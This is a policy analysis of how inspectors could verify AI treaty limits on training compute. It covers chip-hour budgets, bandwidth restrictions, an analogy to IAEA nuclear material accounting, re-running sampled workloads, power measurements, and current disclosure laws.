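Specialised hardware could make it harder to switch chips from inference to training. Most chips that run AI models can also train them, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the study by Scher and Thiergart. The *Summary* suggests that processors specialised for inference, such as Groq's, would probably be inefficient at pre-training, if they worked at all, but that a determined state might use them anyway. MIRI's researchers would prefer chips designed from the start to be incapable of training.

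Most of the world's inference runs on chips that are also used for training. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which supply most of the capacity, also appear to have been used to train six Chinese models, and Amazon's Trainium2 is used for both training and inference.

Other chips lose speed when they switch from serving to training. Measured against Nvidia's GB300, Huawei's Ascends are worth at most half as much in training as in serving, by Cunningham's ratios. DeepSeek's 16,000 Ascends would then equal about 4,000 to 5,000 H100e for training, if a GB300 counts for the same as a GB200. They would still reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week. A fleet of a million H100e would reach it in eight hours, even if every chip trained at a tenth of its normal speed.

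Limiting the bandwidth between chips looks more promising. With 2025 methods, training needs much more bandwidth than inference because the chips must exchange results at every step. Scher and colleagues would therefore let inspectors restrict it, so that a cluster could serve customers but not train on a large scale.

The chips that serve large models need fast links too, so inspectors could break up a cluster only so far. Epoch AI's example of serving a trillion-parameter model uses a rack of 72 GB200 chips, equal to about 182 H100e. One such rack, cut off from the others, would take about half a year to reach 10^24 FLOP. That is slow enough to make a limit on links between racks meaningful, but only if racks can't combine their work over slow connections. MIRI's researchers expect progress in training across separate sites to weaken this kind of restriction, and the draft would ban research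 into such training.

A bandwidth limit would also leave a gap for reinforcement learning, because weakly linked racks could generate the model's attempts while a small, well-connected cluster updated the model. The limit would then restrict only the smaller part of the work.

Distance between data centres makes little difference at the proposed limits. Anthropic's Trainium2 chips are spread across Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi, according to Albergotti, so a single run may have to stay at one site. But Amazon's Indiana campus alone held about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025 and could perform 10^24 FLOP in under two hours.

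### The nuclear precedent

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants, has faced a similar accounting problem for decades. Under the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, states declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and inspectors check those accounts with measurements on site (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). The accounts are meant to detect and deter the diversion of material, according to the IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials*.

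The remainder in these accounts is called material unaccounted for, or MUF. The US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For* defines it, following IAEA documents, as

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock inspectors measured at the beginning of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out and PE is the stock they measured at the end. The part in brackets is the stock the plant should have according to its books, so MUF is the difference between that and the stock measured at the end.

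The meaning of non-zero "material unaccounted for" (MUF) depends on the type of nuclear plant. Where the material comes as separate items, such as fuel rods, MUF should be zero, and any other figure points to a mistake or something more serious, such as theft. Where the plant handles material in bulk, as powder or liquid, the Department of Energy expects a non-zero figure because every measurement has some error and processing leaves material behind. Checking a declared chip stock means counting items, so a single missing chip is a discrepancy. Checking what the chips did is more like bulk accounting, where some discrepancy is expected.

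Nuclear inspectors judge the result against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb. For plutonium, the IAEA uses 8 kilograms.

A hypothetical plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000, ships out 7,980 and ends with 110. Its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 10 kilograms, more than a significant quantity. If each of the four figures has a standard error of 0.5%, the errors on receipts and shipments are about 40 kilograms each, and the errors on the stocks are under 1 kilogram. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the balance is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 56 kilograms, so a MUF of 10 kilograms is well within measurement error.

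Inspectors choose an alarm level by balancing false alarms against missed diversions. If they accept a false alarm in 5% of honest balances and want to catch 95% of diversions, the missing amount has to be about 3.3 times the standard error. For this plant, that is 186 kilograms, or 23 significant quantities.

The error in nuclear material accounts grows with the amount of material that passes through a plant, while the amount needed for a bomb stays the same, so large plants are the hardest to safeguard by accounting alone. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded that the IAEA could not meet its detection goals at large plants that separate plutonium or make fuel from it, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*. He blamed both political and technical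 obstacles.

A chip budget also has a fixed limit and an error that grows with the fleet. By the inspectors' standard of 3.3 standard errors, finding a Grok-sized run on a million H100e requires a standard error of at most 1.4% of the fleet's annual chip-hours, and finding a run at the proposed training limit requires at most 0.003%. If the verifier could account for chip-hours as accurately as the invented plant accounts for plutonium, the smallest run it could reliably find would be about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, 260 times the limit.

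More frequent accounts also bring more false alarms. If each period carried a 5% chance of a false alarm, an honest developer that reported every two weeks would have a 74% chance of at least one in a year.

These figures make the verifier's task look easier than it is. The IAEA publishes target values for the accuracy of its measurements, but there is no comparable standard for converting tokens into chip-hours. The formula for combining errors also assumes that they are independent, but a developer that overstated the chip-hours it used for serving would probably overstate those it used for research too.

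### What computation leaves behind

The nuclear comparison fails at the last term in the MUF formula, the material present at the end of the period. Inspectors at a plant can weigh that material, and weigh it again if they doubt the result. A chip-hour is gone once the hour has passed, and an hour spent on a forbidden run leaves the chip in the same state as an hour spent idle.

The forbidden run produces a model, but the model's size doesn't reveal how much computation went into it. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up 400 gigabytes at one byte each, whether the developer trained it for a day or a year, and it fits on a single storage drive. Plutonium stolen a little at a time also accumulates, but it is heavy and radioactive. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that chips are harder to detect at borders than nuclear material because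 they emit no radiation. It also treats chips as an imperfect counterpart to uranium, since chips do the processing and data are what they process. In that respect a chip is more like a centrifuge, and a budget is an attempt to work out from outside what the chips were running.

Baker explains that IAEA inspectors keep their accounts valid between visits by putting nuclear material in containers that show signs of tampering, or by watching it with cameras. If nobody has touched the material, the earlier measurement still holds. Seals and cameras could also show that nobody had removed a chip, but a chip training a model looks the same on camera as one serving customers.

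Baker's review also suggests that the nuclear system was weaker at detecting undeclared facilities than at accounting for declared material. Its most notable failures in the decades before the 1990s involved such facilities, and Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections. States responded by strengthening the system, and Baker found no known major failures in its strongest version. With chips, the accounts of declared facilities are a weak point too, because a forbidden run can take place in a declared data centre without anything going missing. The verifier can learn what a chip did in the past only from records made at the time, such as logs, power readings or saved copies of a model, and the developer controls most of those.

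## What could inspectors check that outsiders cannot?

Inspectors inside a data centre can physically examine the chips, read the records made while the chips ran, and repeat some of the work to check whether the records are accurate. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, and seven include on-site inspectors. Four include a cryptographic proof that a declared training run took place.

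Inspectors can miscount chips if they rely on labels. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes this year's indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men illegally shipped servers to China and replaced them with replicas that had manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers but no working parts. An inspector who only read the stickers would have credited the fleet with chip-hours it couldn't supply. The paper recommends that inspectors test whether equipment runs and examine its labels for tampering.

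### How compute accounting works

Baker and colleagues describe how inspectors could check a fleet-wide budget. The developer declares every workload it ran on a set of chips. Inspectors re-run random samples to confirm the declarations, add up the verified uses and compare the total with the capacity they have measured on site, for example with electricity meters. If nearly all the capacity has a verified use, too little remains for a large undeclared run.

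Inspectors account for AI chips rather than electricity or skilled people because the chips are more specialised, so inspectors can oversee them without prying into unrelated activities.

Inspectors could re-run samples of the declared work to test whether it is genuine, and compare its total chip-hours with what the declared chips could supply to test whether the list is complete. The comparison also makes forgery harder, because a developer that has accounted for almost all its chip-hours has little computing left to produce false records.

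### Re-running a sample

Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. To check a run, the verifier picks two consecutive copies at random, repeats the declared training from the earlier one and sees whether the result matches the later one. To check inference, the verifier reruns a random sample of users' prompts and compares the answers with the originals. Either check takes a small fraction of the original computing.

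An honest developer's results may not match exactly when rerun, because chips that add the same numbers in a different order can round them differently. Baker and colleagues think developers could remove this variation from inference with little overhead, for example by using whole-number arithmetic. In the few training experiments so far, random variation in the hardware was small compared with the signs of a false declaration.

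The verifier also has to rule out records designed to pass the test when the developer hasn't done the work they describe. One safeguard is to make the developer start from verifiably random numbers and use its training data in a random order. This safeguard doesn't suit reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own training data as it goes, so nobody can fix the order in advance.

A developer hiding a run would want to exaggerate how much computing its other work used. It might declare the same job twice or pad its code with calculations that the chips never performed. The verifier can search for near-duplicate jobs fairly easily, but Baker and colleagues expect padded code to be harder to catch.

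Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of both re-running and compute accounting as "medium", but estimate that re-running would take one to five years to develop and compute accounting less than one. The accounting is only as good as the checks on each use, so a verifier who started within a year would have to rely on simpler evidence, such as a register listing only the type, size and purpose of each job. Scher and Thiergart warn that a developer could split one large run into several innocent-looking entries in such a register.

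### Adding up the hours

The sum is difficult because the verifier can't directly read how much useful work a chip has done. Utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the chip and the software. Repeated operations add to the difficulty. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a developer declares a run at 10^25 FLOP although the chips perform 1.5 × 10^25.

Baker and colleagues offer three ways to do the sum. The simplest is to assume that the developer ran its chips efficiently. The verifier counts the hours for which the chips were active and calculates how many of them the declared work should have taken:

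chip-hours accounted for = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × assumed utilisation)

The verifier assumes a high utilisation, because a developer that exceeded the assumed level would have chip time left over for undeclared work. But an honest developer with less efficient software then can't account for all its chip time. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming a level that developers can reach in practice and helping those that fall short, perhaps by compensating others for sharing their efficiency improvements.

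A verifier can also estimate the number of operations by measuring the energy the chips used and multiplying it by the number of operations a chip performs per unit of energy. It compares this estimate with the declared FLOP. It then has to decide how many repeated operations to allow, and the strictest choice is none.

The last method avoids both assumptions. The verifier learns what pattern of power use or data traffic a declared workload shows from outside, then counts the hours that match it. This fails if a developer can do the same work in fewer hours without changing the pattern, and Baker and colleagues want researchers to find out whether that is possible.

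The methods give very different answers for Scher and Thiergart's run. At 35% of peak speed, counting the repeats, it takes 11.9 million H100-hours.

| How the verifier does the sum | Measured total | Accounted for | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes 50% utilisation | 11.9 million chip-hours | 5.6 million | 53% |
| Counts operations and allows no repeats | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 | 33% |
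| Counts operations and allows half as many again | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^25 | 0% |
| Recognises the pattern of the work | 11.9 million chip-hours | 11.9 million | 0% |

The developer in this example is honest, so the right answer is zero. But the generous allowance that clears it would also clear a developer that repeated nothing and used the other 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the training limit in the MIRI draft treaty, for a secret run.

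Counting operations works better for inference, where chips don't normally repeat any, so a strict allowance for repeats doesn't penalize an honest developer. Assuming that the chips run efficiently works badly, though, because memory limits and uneven demand slow them down. At 65% of peak speed, the figure that fitted Epoch AI's benchmark tests, DeepSeek's service would have needed 22 nodes to read prompts. It used about 95, so a verifier who assumed that speed would have left more than three quarters of them unexplained.

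For training, Baker and colleagues report that developers commonly reach about half of peak speed, which makes an assumed utilisation more reasonable. The verifier can't combine that assumption with a ban on repeated operations, because the fastest way to train usually involves repeating some. A treaty could forbid the repeats, but this would make training substantially less efficient.

Inspectors don't need to do a calculation for every chip-hour. Scher and Thiergart argue that if inspectors have limited the links between small groups of chips so that the groups can't train together, those chips' hours can't have gone into a large conventional training run, however efficiently the chips worked.

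### What each entry would gain

Inside records would help with every entry in the budget, although each one gives something away.

| Entry | Inside record | What the verifier would learn | What the developer would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available chip-hours | Installation and repair logs | When each batch of chips started and stopped work | How fast it is expanding |
| Serving | Hourly token logs for each model, split into new input, cached input and output | The average and peak number of chips that customers needed | Sales volumes and clues to model design |
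| Final training runs | Job schedules and saved copies of the model | Dates, number format and repeated operations | Training methods and data |
| Research compute | A list of jobs with chips and dates | A total that doesn't come from subtraction | Which ideas it is pursuing |
| Idle or broken chips | Job schedules and power readings | Whether the chips were really doing nothing | Very little |
| Rented chips | Contracts and invoices | Who used the chips, when and at what price | Its suppliers and terms |

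Inspections would improve the estimate for inference most. If inspectors had token counts for every model as detailed as DeepSeek's, the 40-fold range for OpenAI's API traffic would shrink to about a factor of two.

Inspectors could settle most disputes over a shortfall by checking job schedules. If a developer claimed that its largest run had started before the period began, they could confirm or refute that in a day or two using a dated schedule, supported by saved copies of the model.

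Research is harder to check, because a job's name and size don't show what it was for. Inspectors could ask the staff. Baker and colleagues describe a way for employees to use a computer that both sides supervise to review their company's declarations, including how it divides its computing among projects. The people who manage a cluster might notice a job missing from the list. Asking staff needs no new technology, but it depends on how many people know about the hidden run and how loyal they are.

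Power readings are most useful alongside other records. Kimpson and colleagues measured an older Nvidia chip, the A100, and calculated how much hidden computing the readings could not rule out if the operator was trying to deceive the verifier. With power data alone, the amount was at least 41% of the declared capacity. In the worst case it was 116%, meaning the readings ruled out nothing. When the verifier could also re-run the declared work, under the tightest restrictions they considered, the amount fell to 5.9%. For a fleet of a million H100e, 5.9% of a year is about 520 million chip-hours, still more than Grok 4's training run took.

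An alarm from such measurements doesn't identify the work either. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests whether a chip's electrical behaviour matches its owner's declaration. Undeclared training, permitted training and work unrelated to AI all produced similar scores, so an alarm meant only that the chip had done something undeclared. An honest operator that forgot to list a job would trigger it too. The whole-facility meter that Kimpson and colleagues simulated has a similar limit, because it responds to the regular rhythm of training, which other loads can share.

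The verifier also has to account for legitimate work that isn't AI, such as physics simulations. Baker and colleagues suggest moving it to ordinary processors or re-running samples of it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a secure processor that would issue receipts for such work and could also confirm that a chip was idle or offline.

### What secrecy would cost

Re-running a workload requires the code, the data and often the model. Scher and Thiergart think that in a world that needed such treaties, this material might be among a government's most sensitive secrets, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons.

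Inspectors could check the developer's files in a small computing centre that both sides have inspected and jointly guard. The files would go in and only a verdict would come out, in the simplest case a yes or no. Scher and Thiergart estimate that building a centre that rivals would trust could take one to six years. Inspectors could instead read the code themselves, which takes less new technology but would reveal the developer's secrets to them.

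Re-running a sample of inference could also expose customers' secrets, because somebody has to keep the prompts, which may contain medical records or classified material. Some AI companies also let customers opt out of having their data stored. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data would add only around 0.01% to the cost of processing it. To protect customers, they propose keeping prompts for only a few days, letting large customers hold their own logs, or having the verifier choose a small random sample to keep without seeing the contents.

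Another option is to exempt small customers, but this would weaken the budget. A small customer might not notice if the developer answered its questions with a model that uses less compute, so the developer could declare more chip-hours for serving than it had used.

A developer can report how many chip-hours went to serving, training and research without handing over any prompts or code. Whether those totals are enough for a verifier is disputed.

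### Are totals enough?

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft published by MIRI, Cankaya expects that neither a model's total training FLOP nor the split between training and inference would be sufficient evidence against hidden AI development or use. He wants monitoring equipment to capture enough evidence to identify every piece of work the chips do. The evidence would stay on the developer's premises, and the verifier would receive only a digital fingerprint of it, which would reveal any later change. The verifier could then pick items at random to inspect in a secure room.

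His case rests partly on rules that states might adopt, such as requiring approval of AI systems before anyone uses them, or banning uses such as fraud and covert influence campaigns. An approved model uses the same number of chip-hours whether it is writing propaganda or tax advice, so even a perfect chip-hour budget could not detect a banned use. Detailed records could also help inspectors check compliance with future rules.

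Sampling can also detect smaller training runs than a budget can, which helps even if the rule is a simple limit on training. On a fleet of a million H100e, about 65 random picks from a year's records would have a 95% chance of hitting a Grok-sized run. For a run at the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, the same chance would take about 33,000 picks. A machine could check that many, whereas a budget for such a fleet could not be precise enough to reveal a run of that size.

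This advantage disappears if the run isn't in the records. Cankaya would capture the evidence at the data centre's network connections so that the developer couldn't leave anything out, but that works only if the equipment covers every connection and nobody tampers with it. He therefore includes resource accounting among his additional safeguards. If the captured work came to only 80% of what the chips could have done, the verifier would have reason to look for the rest.

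Nobody has yet built the whole system, and Cankaya asks readers whether recording everything is "trying too much". He expects governments and companies to accept it only if it costs less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, as much as the hardware it monitors. For a million chips at $35,000 each, 1% is $350 million. He also worries that an agreement would collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as cheating. If one honest check in 10,000 failed by accident, 33,000 checks would produce about three false alarms.

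Baker and colleagues argue that some rules require much less information about how chips are used. A limit on how many chips a country owns requires none. For a rule that covers only AI development, the verifier could establish how much computing went to development and how much to everything else, then closely examine only the development part. If a developer used half its computing for serving, this would halve the amount that inspectors had to examine closely. But this approach requires a reliable way to separate development from other uses, which is hard for reinforcement learning because it consists mostly of inference.

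Totals can help inspectors decide where to go even when they can't prove compliance. Visits are expensive, and the US agency that enforces chip export controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security, already lacks the money and technology to do its job well, according to Avellar and Grunewald. To check where chips are, they recommend starting with a cheap remote test and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. A verifier could use a budget in the same way, first asking for an explanation of any gap and then, if the answer was poor, moving on to more samples, interviews and visits at that site. Baker and colleagues describe a similar escalation for any ambiguous finding, which could end with the verifier demanding that the suspect chips be switched off during the investigation.

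Using the compute budget to choose which sites to inspect is sensible as long as a clean result doesn't exempt anyone from inspection. A small run hidden in a large fleet would not show up as a discrepancy in the budget, so inspectors who visited only suspicious sites would miss it. Some inspections would have to be random, and large fleets would need more of them.

The case for recording every workload is strongest when the limit is low, the fleet is large or the rule concerns what a model is used for. If a treaty only limits training runs the size of Grok 4's, a compute budget based on good internal records and backed by a few dozen random checks might be enough.

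### What companies have to disclose now

Existing AI laws mostly concern individual models. The EU AI Act uses a model's training computation to decide whether it faces stricter rules, and requires developers to document that figure. California's frontier AI law of 2025 defines the developers it covers by the computation used for a single model, and requires them to provide safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither requires a developer to report how its whole fleet's chip-hours are divided among uses. New York's RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January 2027, and the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary.

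US export rules require something like a declared chip stock from some data centres. Avellar and Grunewald report that data centres with Data Center Validated End User status must keep inventory logs and send the US government reports twice a year. Ordinary buyers don't have to keep inventory logs, but Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring them to. They also propose auditing how much computing capacity cloud companies supply to each customer. They rate these audits "medium" for effectiveness and class them as novel because nobody yet uses them to enforce export controls.

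The most detailed official figures on chip use have come from disclosures required by securities law. Anthropic had to publish its cost of revenue and its total computing bill to sell shares, but it reported them in dollars, not chip-hours.
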